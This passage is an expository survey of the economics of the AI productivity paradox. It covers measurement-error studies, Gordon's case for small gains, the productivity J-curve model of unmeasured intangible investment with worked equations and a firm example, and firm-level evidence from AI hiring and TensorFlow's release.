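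The economist Martin Baily had expected mismeasurement to explain much of the slowdown, but wrote that the paper had changed his mind. He still warned against concluding that the statistics are accurate. They barely account for better hospital care, for example, so productivity growth may be much higher than reported even if it really has slowed.

Together, the two studies make it very unlikely that mismeasurement explains most of the slowdown, though it could explain part of it. They cover the period up to 2015, before firms used AI widely.

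### Errors in one firm's figures

Both studies were about a whole country's output. Mismeasurement of that kind cannot explain why one company's productivity fails to rise after it adopts AI. If an insurer uses free software to process the same claims with fewer staff, its output per worker rises whether or not anyone records the software's value. Consumers' gains from free search or video do not enter the insurer's accounts.

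Studies of firms can misidentify which firms use AI. Suppose AI raises productivity by 4%, but half of the firms that a dataset lists as users have never adopted it. If the dataset has no other errors, the listed firms will appear only 2% more productive than the others. This error does not affect GDP, and neither does the pricing error that made one of two equally efficient furniture makers look more productive.

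Unrecorded assets, such as the forecasting system that the 20 specialists built, cause problems at both levels. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that much of AI's value may be specific to one firm, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess. A program that predicts what one retailer's customers will buy may be worth little to a retailer with different customers, so there is often no market price to use.

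### Gordon's case for small gains

With the case for mismeasurement weakened, the main alternative to lags was that the gains might be small. Gordon (2018), the best-known advocate of this view, calculated in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* that output per hour in the whole American economy grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75% from 1970 to 2006 and 0.97% from 2006 to 2016. Over this longer period, the boom that began in the mid-1990s was the exception. In his comment on Byrne and colleagues, he described it as a one-time conversion in which offices replaced typewriters, calculating machines and filing cabinets with computers. Growth then returned to roughly its rate before 1995.

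He argued that new inventions added less to productivity than those of 1996 to 2006 because digital technology had matured, not because people had run out of things to invent. Patent data partly supported him, since the United States was issuing patents faster than in earlier decades while productivity growth fell. Education levels were also rising more slowly than before, which weakened one of the main sources of growth in the 20th century. He expected robots and AI to have an "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" effect, since they were replacing workers slowly and only in a minority of industries.

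Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that past productivity growth is a poor guide to the future. In American data since 1948, they found that labour productivity growth over one decade explained less than 1% of the variation in growth over the next. The equation they fitted predicts growth of about 2.1% a year after a decade at 1.3%, and about 2.2% after a decade at 2.8%. A forecaster using past productivity figures could not have predicted the coming slowdown in 1970 or the coming boom in 1990.

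The reply works against anyone who simply extends the recent trend, but it is less decisive than the tiny percentage suggests. The 50 observations overlap heavily, and fewer than seven separate decades fit between 1948 and 2016, so a moderate link between growth in one decade and the next could easily go undetected. The reply also does not answer Gordon's reasons for pessimism, because slower gains in education and a mature computer industry would hold back growth whatever the correlation between decades. By the same reasoning, the slow starts of electricity and computers are weak evidence that AI will follow the same course.

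## The productivity J-curve: a model of unmeasured investment, 2018 to 2021

In 2017, the only way to test the lag explanation was to wait. A year later, the same three economists turned it into a model that estimates the error in productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) starts from the idea that firms adopting a general-purpose technology produce both goods to sell and intangible assets for their own use. National accounts leave out most of these assets. The economists revised the paper in January 2020 and published it in a journal in 2021.

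While firms are building unmeasured assets, measured productivity growth is too low because part of what their staff produce goes uncounted. Once the assets are in use, measured growth is too high because the extra goods they help produce are counted as a gain in efficiency. Plotted over time, the error falls and then rises, forming a J. The economist Larry Summers compared this to an older J-curve in trade. When a currency falls, imports immediately cost more, so the country's trade balance worsens at first, then improves as buyers and producers adjust.

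In the model, the dip and the rise are both measurement errors, and true productivity need not fall. Firms may also lose real output while they reorganise, as American factories that adopted AI did, but the J-curve appears even without such losses.

### Intangible assets as output and as input

The first draft of *The Productivity J-Curve*, from October 2018, describes a company that wants to use machine learning. The company writes software for online orders and teaches its customers to use it. Employees doing this work are not making goods, so the company seems to produce less with the same staff. When the new system starts to yield returns, the same staff and machines seem to have become much more productive.

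The model begins with the standard way of measuring TFP:

Y = A F(K, L)

F is any production function with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles output. The Cobb-Douglas function is one example. If markets are competitive, each input earns what it adds to output. Writing g for a growth rate, r for the rental price of capital and w for the wage, TFP growth is

g_A = g_Y − (rK/Y) g_K − (wL/Y) g_L

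Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives 30% of income. TFP growth is then 3 − 1.2 − 0.7, or 1.1%.

Now let firms also make intangible assets. U is the stock of these assets, I_U is the amount firms add in a year, and φ is the price of a unit of it relative to goods. The true relation is

Y + φI_U = A∗ F∗(K, U, L)

A∗ is true TFP. The intangible assets appear on the left because firms make them and on the right because firms use them. The standard calculation therefore misses the intangible assets that staff and machines make, and the contribution of intangible assets to making goods. It also misses the use of intangible assets to make more intangible assets, but there the missing input and the missing output partly offset each other.

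The model uses η (the Greek letter eta) for the share of total output that goes unmeasured:

η = φI_U / (Y + φI_U)

Total output grows at a weighted average of the two growth rates, (1 − η) g_Y + η g_I, where g_I is the growth rate of intangible investment. Subtracting the contributions of all three inputs, each weighted by its share of total output, gives true TFP growth:

g_A∗ = (1 − η) [g_A − (r_U U/Y) g_U] + η g_I

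Here r_U is the rental price of intangible capital. The error in measured growth is the difference between g_A and g_A∗:

g_A − g_A∗ = η (g_A − g_I) + (1 − η) (r_U U/Y) g_U

The g_I term represents missing output, which makes measured growth too low whenever intangible investment grows faster than measured TFP. The g_U term represents missing input, which makes measured growth too high. When a technology is new, firms have few intangible assets in use but are rapidly building more, so the missing output is larger than the missing input. Later, firms have a large stock of these assets and investment in them grows slowly, so the missing input is larger.

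### The correction formula

Statisticians cannot apply that equation directly, because they do not know what intangible capital earns. They seldom know what ordinary capital earns either, so they usually take labour's share of income and give the rest to capital. This creates another error, since the remainder includes the earnings of intangible assets and leaves out the income that firms paid people to build them. All income must add up to total output:

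rK + r_U U + wL = Y + φI_U

The shares of the two kinds of capital in measured output therefore add up to 1 − wL/Y + φI_U/Y. If firms have to buy ordinary and intangible capital together, the two stocks will grow at similar rates, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that g_U equals g_K. The equation then shrinks to

g_A∗ = (1 − η) g_A + η (g_I − g_K)

Suppose measured TFP grows by 0.4% a year, unmeasured intangible investment is 5% of total output, and capital grows by 2%. If this investment grows by 10%, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × (10 − 2), or 0.78%, nearly twice the measured rate. If it stops growing, true TFP growth is 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × (0 − 2), or 0.28%, and the measured rate is too high.

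The errors cancel exactly when intangible investment grows faster than capital by the rate of measured TFP growth, here 2.4%. In a mature economy, where intangible investment and capital grow at the same rate, measured growth is too high by η times g_A, or 0.02 percentage points here. A country can therefore own a large stock of unrecorded assets and still measure productivity growth almost correctly, as long as that stock grows steadily.

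### Seven years at one firm

Suppose a firm has a fixed staff and set of machines that can produce $100 million of output a year. For five years it moves some of its people from making goods to building an ordering system and training customers and staff to use it. The system does not wear out, and every $1 million invested in it adds $0.1 million a year to output from the following year, a return of 10%.

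| Year | New intangible assets, $m | Intangible assets at start of year, $m | Recorded value added, $m | Total output, $m | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | −2.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 96.2 | 100.2 | −1.8% |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 94.6 | 100.6 | −1.7% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 97.2 | 101.2 | +2.7% |
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 99.6 | 101.6 | +2.5% |
| 6 | 0 | 18 | 101.8 | 101.8 | +2.2% |
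| 7 | 0 | 18 | 101.8 | 101.8 | 0.0% |

Staff and machines never change, so measured TFP moves exactly with recorded value added, falling for three years and then climbing above its starting point. True TFP does not change. Total output rises only because the firm has more intangible capital, and the $1.8 million gain by year 6 is the 10% return on $18 million of that capital.

Measured growth turns positive in year 4, although the firm is still putting $4 million into the system. Growth depends on the change in unrecorded investment, which fell from $6 million to $4 million that year. If the firm had raised its investment by 10% a year, matching the rate of return, the system's extra output would have balanced the extra work on it, and recorded value added would have stayed flat.

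From year 6 each worker produces more goods than before, but this gain is the return on an earlier investment, not an improvement in efficiency. Over the five years of building, the firm gave up $14.4 million of recorded value added, which will take eight more years to earn back, even before interest.

Unmeasured investment can explain weak productivity inside a company, whereas the missing value of free digital services could not. A real firm would have other sources of growth, so the dip in measured productivity would usually appear as slow growth rather than an outright fall.

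### Reading intangible assets from share prices

The formula requires an estimate of firms' intangible investment. Company accounts do not record most of it, but stock prices may reflect it, because investors value the whole company, including assets missing from its balance sheet. Suppose a firm buys computers and trains specialists to use them. If each $1 of computers is associated with $3 of market value, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that the firm also has $2 of unrecorded assets for each $1 of computers.

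In the model, the market value V of a firm is the sum of its recorded assets, each multiplied by what a unit is worth to investors once it is installed:

V = λ_1 K_1 + λ_2 K_2 + …

If z is the price of a unit of recorded investment and φ is the value of the unrecorded assets that come with it, then λ = z + φ. The ratio λ/z, called the intangible multiplier, is a version of Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. A multiplier of 1 means there are no unrecorded assets, while a multiplier of 3 means each dollar of recorded investment comes with two dollars of unrecorded assets.

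The economists estimated the multiplier for R&D from about 268,000 annual records of American listed companies between 1962 and 2017. They measured how market value varied with total assets on the balance sheet and with the stock of past R&D spending. Investors valued $1 of ordinary assets at almost exactly $1, and $1 of R&D at between $2.16 and $2.84, depending on the comparison. The lowest figure came from comparing each firm with itself over time.

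Part of that premium reflects other spending. When the economists also accounted for a stock of past selling, general and administrative costs, a common stand-in for organisation capital, the value of $1 of R&D fell to between $1.51 and $1.95. The administrative stock was also worth more than it had cost. They conclude that each dollar of R&D goes with around $1 of intangible assets, or as much as $2.50 if the administrative spending also counts as a recorded asset.

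Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had no comparable company data for software and hardware, so they used a multiplier from earlier research. In 2002, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Yang had estimated that each $1 of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. The model rounds this down to $10, which means $9 of unrecorded assets for each recorded dollar. If recorded software investment were 1% of GDP, firms would be creating unrecorded assets worth another 9% of GDP every year.

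### Estimates for the United States

R&D barely affects the result, even though it comes with many hidden assets. American firms have invested in R&D at a steady pace for decades, so the missing output and the missing input nearly cancel. Correcting for R&D alone lowers the level of American TFP at the end of 2017 by 1.6%.

Hardware produced a small J-curve. The measurement error became noticeable in the 1990s, and correcting for it raises the level of TFP at the end of 2016 by 3.2%. Hardware investment slowed after the dot-com crash and again at the start of the 2008 recession, so the official figures slightly overstated productivity growth in parts of the past two decades.

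Software accounts for most of the correction. Firms increased software investment faster than other investment for most of the period, and by the start of 2017 corrected TFP was 12.4% above the official level. In the late 1990s the official figures understated annual TFP growth by as much as 1.25 percentage points because of software. The error had shrunk to almost nothing by 2010 and grew again to 0.3 points by the end of 2016.

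*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimated that, after adjusting for intangible assets related to hardware and software, American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. The first draft estimated 22%, partly because it measured productivity growth against recorded output only, while the revised formula uses total output, including the intangible assets. The size of the revision suggests that 15.9% is a rough figure.

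Correcting the level of productivity does not necessarily explain why its growth slowed. The corrected level was already 11.3% above the official one at the end of 2004, so most of the gap opened before the slowdown began.

| TFP growth, % a year | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Corrected for intangibles | 2.20 | 0.71 | 1.49 |

The correction makes the slowdown larger, as better price indexes did in the calculations of Byrne and colleagues. The economists who had proposed lags to explain the paradox found that the measurement error in their model could not account for it. They assumed that the software multiplier stayed at 10 throughout, and they note that the corrected slowdown would be smaller if firms needed more intangible assets per dollar of software after 2004. Boppart and Li (2021), in *Productivity slowdown*, reviewed the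 wider research on measurement and also concluded that errors were unlikely to explain the slowdown in TFP growth.

A technology's benefits may still take time to arrive, as the original idea held, but if these estimates are right, they rule out the claim that the benefits had already arrived and were missing from the statistics.

### The small effect of AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had too little data to estimate a correction for AI, so they calculated how much unrecorded investment in AI it would take to explain the slowdown in American growth. GDP grew by 2.17% a year from 2010 to 2017, down from 2.72% a year from 2000 to 2007. The difference of 0.55 points was worth $107 billion in 2017, when GDP was $19.5 trillion. Companies recorded $26 billion to $39 billion of investment in AI in 2016. To fill the gap, each recorded dollar would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded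 assets.

The economists considered that plausible, since the estimate for computers was much higher. They also cited work by Rock, who found that each dollar firms spent on engineers' wages was associated with about $11.90 of market value, with a standard error of $4.93. If that figure holds for AI specialists, much of what a company gains from hiring them would not appear in its accounts.

The calculation overstates how much of the shortfall AI could explain, because missing output lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. A steady $107 billion a year of hidden investment would reduce growth only in the first year. To reduce growth by 0.55 points in each of seven years, hidden investment would have to rise by about $107 billion every year, to roughly $750 billion. Even with a multiplier of 10, the 2016 investment figures imply only about $230 billion to $350 billion. The economists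 thought that AI explained little of the shortfall before 2017, when firms had invested far less in it, and described its effect on measured productivity as "small but growing".

Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk based on the paper, reached a similar result for Australia. He started from a forecast that Australian firms would invest $1.9 billion in AI that year. If each dollar came with $5 of hidden assets, GDP would be 0.4% higher than the official figure. With AI investment expected to grow by 24% a year, the hidden assets would add only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth. Syverson said AI investment before 2020 was probably too small to affect national figures.

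### Market power and optimism

The valuation method deliberately leaves the intangible assets out of the comparison, so that the figure for R&D or software includes the value of whatever accompanies it. Statisticians normally try to avoid this kind of omission. Any other reason investors pay more for companies with a lot of R&D also raises the figure, and the method counts that increase as hidden capital.

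Market power can also raise a company's market value above the cost of its recorded assets, even if it has built nothing else. A drug maker with a patent, or a software company with no serious rival, can charge high prices, and investors will pay for those future profits. The model leaves this out because it assumes perfect competition, in which a company is worth no more than its assets.

Investors can also be too optimistic, and small errors matter because hidden assets are what remains after subtracting recorded assets from market value. A company with $100 million of recorded assets and a market value of $150 million would have $50 million of hidden assets. If investors have overvalued the company by 20%, it is worth $125 million, and its hidden assets are $25 million, half the estimate. The multiplier for R&D varied a lot from year to year, which is easier to explain by changes in investors'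 mood than by changes in what firms had built. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that markets are right on average, and they do not claim to show that intangible assets cause the higher values.

Two of their results support the method. General optimism should raise the value of all assets, but investors valued ordinary assets at almost exactly what they cost. The premium on R&D also remained when the economists compared each firm with itself over time, so a permanent advantage such as a famous brand cannot fully explain it. Neither result helps with software, which drives the 15.9%, because its multiplier of 10 comes from an earlier study whose 95% range runs from about 4 to 20. At a multiplier of 5, the correction for software would be roughly half as large, though the gap would still have been growing in 2017.

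The assumption that intangible assets grow at the same rate as other capital is also least plausible when a technology is new. If the firm in the example raises its hidden investment by 10% a year, measured TFP is correctly flat. But its stock of machines is not growing, so the simplified formula adds η times 10% to its productivity growth. With hidden investment at 4% of total output, the formula overstates that growth by 0.4 percentage points a year. The software correction may be too large for the same reason.

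### The same method in five countries

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the formula to listed firms in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They estimated a multiplier for software directly instead of borrowing one, and found that official figures understated American TFP growth for almost the whole period. The error reached 1.6 percentage points in 2019. Software could account for up to 1.4 of those points, about twice the largest software error that the original method gives for the years after 2006.

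In the other four countries the errors were much smaller. Software lowered measured growth in Britain and Germany by less than 0.4 points in most years, and the estimates for France and Japan were nearly flat. Britain had a small J-curve from organisation capital, which lowered measured growth by up to 0.8 points and then raised it after 2018. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that firms elsewhere used software that American companies had paid to develop, and were reluctant to reorganise their own operations around it.

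If they are right, hidden investment cannot explain why productivity growth slowed in nearly every rich country. But the American result could also reflect high share prices rather than hidden investment. The largest technology companies are American, and if investors paid more for them in the 2010s because of their market dominance or high hopes for their future, the method would count the premium as intangible capital.

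The estimates are also fragile. Bounfour and colleagues had no software figures for individual firms, so they multiplied each firm's total assets by the average share of software in its industry. This method cannot distinguish a retailer that invests heavily in software from one that does not. For software subscriptions, they applied a cost share from a survey of Japanese firms to all five countries.

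Some of their multipliers were below 1, including those for software in France and Japan, which would mean that investors valued software at less than it cost. They treated these low figures as anomalies and replaced them with the estimate for all five countries. Replacing the low figures while keeping the high ones pushes the results towards finding hidden assets. They report that their conclusions did not change when they set the low figures to exactly 1, which supports the comparison between countries more than it supports the method.

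Bijnens, Konings and Putseys (2025), in *Unveiling the J-curve*, found that the distortion was large compared with measured TFP growth of about 1% a year, and that it was strongest in small, young firms with little capital. A multiplier estimated from listed American companies may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

### When the curve should turn

The model does not predict how long the dip will last, the same weakness the lag explanation had in 2017. Measured growth recovers when unmeasured investment slows, which depends on how long firms keep finding new things to build. For hardware, the recovery began after the dot-com crash, within about a decade of the measurement error becoming noticeable. For software, it had not clearly begun by 2017, and in 2022 Syverson said only that the first half of the software curve might be over. Low interest rates could make the dip last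 longer, because they encourage firms to invest in projects that take years to pay off.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe one finding that would prove them wrong. They say that if spending on a new technology is not accompanied by significant intangible assets, the technology does not qualify as general-purpose at that time. But the evidence for those assets would again be market value, which also rises when investors expect too much.

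A failed project is hard to tell from a successful one in this example. Suppose a second firm spends the same amounts on a system that never works. Its recorded value added is $98 million in year 1, $96 million in year 2 and $94 million in year 3. The successful firm recorded $94.6 million in year 3, less than 1% more. Investors who expected both systems to work would value the two firms about equally. The second firm's productivity really has fallen, because its staff spent three years making something worthless.

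The failed firm's measured TFP also recovers, growing by about 2% a year from year 4 to year 6 as its people go back to making goods. A rebound therefore does not show that the investment paid off. By year 6 the failed firm is back at $100 million and the successful one has reached $101.8 million, and only that $1.8 million difference distinguishes a J-curve from a failed investment.

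## Firms that hired AI specialists, 2010 to 2018: growth without productivity

The J-curve model estimates hidden investment from share prices, which also rise when investors are too optimistic. Babina and colleagues measured investment in AI more directly, by counting the people firms employed to build it. They argue that the number of such staff is a good measure because AI depends more on expertise than on equipment. Researchers usually publish new algorithms, so any firm can use them, but it still needs people who can apply them to its own data.

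### Finding AI workers in resumes and job advertisements

The data company Cognism supplied job histories for 535 million people worldwide, including about 64% of the American workforce in 2018. People describe their jobs in many different ways, so the researchers took the words that indicated AI work from job advertisements, in which another data company, Burning Glass, had labelled the required skills in standard terms. They scored each of about 15,000 skills by the share of advertisements asking for it that also asked for a core AI skill.

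The core skills were AI, machine learning, computer vision (software that interprets images) and natural language processing (software that handles text and speech). "Recurrent neural network" scored 0.965, while "data modelling" scored 0.04. A list of AI terms written in advance might have missed new tools or included general statistical ones.

The researchers scored each advertisement by averaging the scores of the skills it required, and counted it as an AI job if the average was above 0.1. An advertisement that asks for TensorFlow (0.9), data modelling (0.04) and Microsoft Office (0.003) scores 0.31, so it counts as an AI job. If it asked for quantitative analysis (0.03) instead of TensorFlow, it would score 0.02 and fall below the threshold.

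To identify AI workers from resumes, the researchers searched for the 67 highest-scoring terms in each person's job titles and descriptions, and in any patents, publications and awards from around the same time. One match was enough to classify someone as an AI worker in that year. The researchers preferred resumes as their main measure because job advertisements show only whom a firm wants to hire, and they miss specialists gained by buying an AI start-up. The two measures were only moderately correlated across firms in 2018, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but they led to similar results.

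The count could miss firms that buy AI from outside, so the researchers also searched the resumes for about a hundred commercial AI products, such as IBM Watson. Including them made little difference. The count also gives a junior analyst the same weight as an expert trained to the scientific frontier, though *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI* (Baviskar, Wu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a shortage of such experts limits where AI spreads.

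### Comparing 2010 with 2018

The researchers started with 3,735 listed American companies outside the technology sector. They could match 1,993 of them to at least 20 American resumes in both 2010 and 2018. Of these, 1,472 still had sales and employees in 2018, and 1,052 had complete data. For each outcome, such as sales, they estimated

change in log outcome = β × change in the AI share of staff + industry effect + controls + error

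The changes run from 2010 to 2018, and the AI share is in standard deviations, so β is the change in the outcome associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share. The controls include each firm's size, cash and age in 2010, and the wages and education of workers in its area. Firms with more resumes get more weight, so the results mainly describe large employers.

The table gives the estimates with all controls. They are changes in logarithms multiplied by 100, which the researchers read as percentages. This approximation is less accurate for large changes, so an estimate of 19.5 corresponds to an exact increase of 21.5%. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

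| Outcome | Estimate, % | Standard error | 95% interval, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 19.5 | 6.9 | 6.0 to 33.0 |
| Employment | 18.1 | 8.6 | 1.2 to 35.0 |
| Market value | 22.3 | 8.6 | 5.4 to 39.2 |
| Cost of goods sold | 17.7 | 5.3 | 7.3 to 28.1 |
| Operating expenses | 19.1 | 6.5 | 6.4 to 31.8 |
| Sales per worker | 1.3 | 2.2 | −3.0 to 5.6 |
| TFP | −0.3 | 3.7 | −7.6 to 7.0 |
| Process patents | 1.4 | 5.4 | −9.2 to 12.0 |

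Sales, staff and costs all grew by nearly the same proportion. Suppose two retailers each had 10,000 workers and $3 billion of sales, and one then hired one standard deviation more AI staff than the other. If the other did not grow, the one that hired more AI staff would end with 11,810 workers and about $3.59 billion of sales. Its sales per worker would be about $303,600 instead of $300,000.

The market value of firms that invested in AI also rose in line with their sales. If these firms had been building large hidden assets, as in the J-curve model, their market value should have risen faster than their sales. The two increases differed by about three points, which is too little, given the standard errors, to show that it did.

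The researchers followed firms year by year and found that those that later invested in AI had not been growing faster beforehand. Their sales rose two to three years after they added AI staff. The result held when they accounted for firms' investment in robots, other information technology and data analysis, and for their growth from 2000 to 2008.

### Productivity gains that the study could have missed

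The published estimates are consistent with gains of up to 5.6% in sales per worker and 7.0% in TFP over eight years, or about 0.7% and 0.9% a year if spread evenly. Either gain, at its maximum, would have been substantial compared with national productivity growth of 1.3% a year.

He (2022), one of the four researchers, presented earlier estimates in the slides *Productivity Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*. The estimated change in sales per worker was −0.6%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval ran from −7.5% to 6.3%. For TFP, the estimate was 0.4% and the interval ran from −6.5% to 7.3%. The published study narrowed the interval for sales per worker but hardly changed the one for TFP.

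AI staff could have been very profitable without the study detecting it, because there were so few of them. A firm at the 95th percentile raised the AI share of its staff by 0.62 percentage points. Suppose a firm with 10,000 workers pays 70% of its value added in wages and hires 60 specialists at three times the average wage, which costs about 1.3% of its value added. If they produce twice what they cost, value added rises by 2.5% and value added per worker by 1.9%. One standard deviation may be about this size, and a gain of 1.9% is well inside the interval for sales per worker. The study can rule out a transformation of productivity but not a good return on the specialists' wages.

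The same numbers make the growth estimates look surprisingly large. If 60 specialists were associated with 1,810 more employees, that is about 30 per specialist. Babina and colleagues compare AI workers with inventors, who are also a tiny share of the workforce (0.13% to 0.24%) but can have a large effect on a firm. Complementary investments may account for part of the growth. It is also possible that ambitious firms hire AI staff while opening branches and launching products, and would have grown quickly anyway.

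The researchers also tested whether productivity gains were delayed. They compared firms' AI hiring between 2010 and 2014 with their productivity growth through 2018 and found no significant gain. They also note that the J-curve implies lost output at first, whereas sales at these firms rose within two to three years. But the test covers at most eight years after hiring, and much less for many firms. In Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data, the largest returns to computers appeared only over five to seven years.

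### Ties to universities strong in AI

Babina and colleagues used firms' ties to universities strong in AI as an instrumental variable to separate the effect of AI hiring from that of ambition. They identified AI researchers by their publications in 355 journals and conference proceedings. A university counted as strong in AI if it was in the top 5% for the number of such researchers in any year from 2005 to 2009. Smaller technical colleges with a high share of AI researchers also counted. Only half of the 20 highest-ranked American universities qualified. The instrument is the share of a firm's scientists and engineers in 2010 who had graduated from an AI-strong university. For a firm with 100 engineers, 30 of them from Carnegie Mellon or Stanford and the rest from universities with little AI research, its value is 0.3.

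Firms tend to keep recruiting from the same universities, and on average they took 44% of their new graduates from just five. Between 2012 and 2018, the share of new graduates who went into AI jobs tripled to about 1.5% at AI-strong universities but stayed below 0.5% elsewhere.

With the instrument and all controls, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff raised sales by 31.7%, employment by 33.0% and market value by 36.0%. If AI hiring were only a symptom of rapid growth, these estimates should have been smaller than the simple ones. They were larger, but much less precise. The confidence interval for sales runs from about 2% to 61%, and the two sets of estimates are not statistically distinguishable. The instrumented estimates showed no significant productivity gain either.

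Regional growth may explain part of these effects. Firms hired 38% of their new graduates from universities in their own state, so a firm with many Stanford engineers was probably in California, whose economy might have been growing quickly for other reasons. When the researchers compared only firms in the same state, the estimate for sales fell from 46.7% to 31.7%. The lower estimate may still reflect some regional growth, since some cities grow much faster than others in the same state.

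### Why new products enlarge a firm without making it more efficient

In Babina and colleagues' model, AI can help a firm grow through process innovation and product innovation. Process innovation lowers the cost of making existing products, as when the equipment maker Caterpillar uses AI to manage its inventory. Product innovation gives the firm new or better things to sell, such as Caterpillar's "smart" machines or a trading platform that JPMorgan built with AI. AI makes product innovation cheaper because it can predict from data which experiments are worth running and what customers are likely to want.

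Suppose a firm sells ten products, each bringing in $300 million and needing 1,000 workers, so sales per worker are $300,000.

- If AI lets it make the same products with 900 workers each, sales per worker rise to about $333,000.
- If AI helps it launch two more products like the others, the firm grows by 20% but sales per worker remain $300,000.
- If the two new products bring in only $240 million each, sales per worker fall to $290,000, although the firm still earns more profit as long as each new product covers its costs.

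How a new product affects a firm's productivity depends on whether the firm makes it more or less efficiently than its old ones. Managers may still be right to launch a product that lowers average productivity, since they care about profit rather than sales per worker.

The evidence that AI investors followed the product route is mixed. An increase of one standard deviation in AI staff was associated with about 24% more product patents (95% interval roughly 18% to 30%), but no detectable rise in process patents. Trademarks, which firms register when they are ready to sell something new, rose by about 13%, but the interval just includes zero. The product descriptions in AI investors' annual reports also changed more from one year to the next, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers added the controls.

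The researchers identified AI workers partly by their AI patents, so a firm that patented more would seem to employ more AI staff. This could exaggerate the link between AI hiring and patenting. The results were similar when the researchers measured AI hiring from job advertisements, which do not depend on patents, so this problem probably explains little of the link.

The researchers also did not observe how much of each firm's extra sales came from new products. They showed that firms that invested in AI grew and patented more products, and inferred that the products caused the growth. If AI had instead helped firms advertise existing products or open more branches, sales and staff could still have grown at similar rates. The cost figures do fit the product explanation, since cheaper processes should have lowered costs relative to sales.

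### Large firms and flatter hierarchies

The growth did not extend to the smallest firms. Babina and colleagues divided the companies in each industry into three equal groups by employment in 2010 and estimated, for each group, the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Size in 2010 | Sales, % | Employment, % | Market value, % |
|---|---|---|---|
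| Smallest third | −0.1 (2.1) | −2.1 (3.1) | 0.8 (5.1) |
| Middle third | 18.3 (5.0) | 15.7 (5.5) | 17.0 (5.0) |
| Largest third | 20.4 (7.6) | 18.2 (9.1) | 24.2 (9.9) |

Babina and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to data. Large firms collect more records of their customers and operations through ordinary business, and AI needs such records to predict well. Large firms also find it harder to keep growing through new products, so a technology that makes development cheaper may help them more. However, the middle third of firms did almost as well as the largest, so the main difference is between the smallest firms, which were still listed companies, and the rest.

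If the firms that grow are already more productive, the economy can become more productive without any firm raising its own productivity. Take two firms with 1,000 workers each, one producing $200,000 per worker and the other $100,000. The average is $150,000. If the first firm grows by 20%, the average rises by 3%, to about $154,500. He reported that growth from AI was strongest in the largest and most productive firms. But he also cited research suggesting that such gains may not last, because dominant firms face less competition and have less reason to innovate. Industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. One standard deviation more AI staff in an industry was associated with a rise of about 1.4 percentage points in the largest firm's market share.

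Firms that invested in AI also reorganised, shifting towards junior staff, according to a chapter by the same four researchers in *Technology, Productivity, and Economic Growth* (2025), edited by Basu, Eldridge and colleagues. Cognism had sorted employees by seniority, based on their job titles, using a model trained on more than 20,000 hand-classified titles. Among 1,218 firms, one standard deviation more AI staff was associated with a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the share of junior employees, while the shares of middle and senior managers each fell by 0.8 points. In the average firm, the junior share rose by only 0.18 points.

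Growing firms may hire more junior people whatever technology they use, but the result held when the researchers accounted for sales growth. They favour an explanation from economic theory, in which staff who can get answers from software refer fewer problems to their managers. Each manager can then supervise more people, so the firm needs fewer layers of management.

AI investors' staff also became better educated. The share without a college degree fell by about seven percentage points, and the shares with bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees all rose. As a measure of productivity, sales per worker misses this change because it counts workers with and without degrees equally. If AI investors employed more expensive people but sold no more per worker, they may have been getting slightly less from each dollar of wages.

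These changes resemble those that Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found at firms with many computers. If flatter hierarchies and skilled staff are complementary investments, firms that invested in AI had begun to make them by 2018, but their productivity had not yet risen detectably.

### TensorFlow and the value of AI skills

Daniel Rock, one of the economists behind the J-curve, gives another reason why market value can rise without a rise in productivity. Rock (2022) argues in *Engineering value*, first circulated in 2019, that people with scarce skills would collect the full value of those skills in wages if the labour market were perfectly competitive. A firm gains from its employees' skills only if it owns something that makes those skills more useful and that rivals cannot easily copy, such as its data or its business processes.

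In November 2015 Google unexpectedly released TensorFlow, its internal software, to the public. Deep learning became easier to learn, and people began adding AI skills to their LinkedIn profiles much faster. Investors could now expect AI talent to become more plentiful and cheaper. This would make firms that already owned data and systems suited to AI more valuable, just as an expected fall in fuel prices makes a haulage company more valuable.

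Rock used more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn to measure the AI skills of listed firms. He then compared changes in market value after TensorFlow's release at firms with more and less AI skill. His main estimate is that each 1% more exposure to AI skills added about $11 million to the market value of firms with assets that complement AI. A comparison limited to firms in the third and fourth quintiles of AI skill gave nearly $3.3 million. The estimates depend heavily on the method. However, market value did not rise similarly with related skills that TensorFlow did not affect, which makes a general boom in technology shares a less likely explanation.

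Changes in a firm's AI skills did not explain changes in its revenue productivity between 2014 and 2017. Rock concludes that the release of TensorFlow raised the price of assets that firms already owned, rather than the firms' output or the quantity of those assets. An economist who inferred hidden investment from share prices would have found a surge at these firms in late 2015, even though they had built little new.

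Rock's result agrees with that of Babina and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence about long-run productivity because his data end about two years after the release. His result also reflects investors' expectations, which could turn out to be wrong.

### Studies of AI use in Germany, Canada and the OECD

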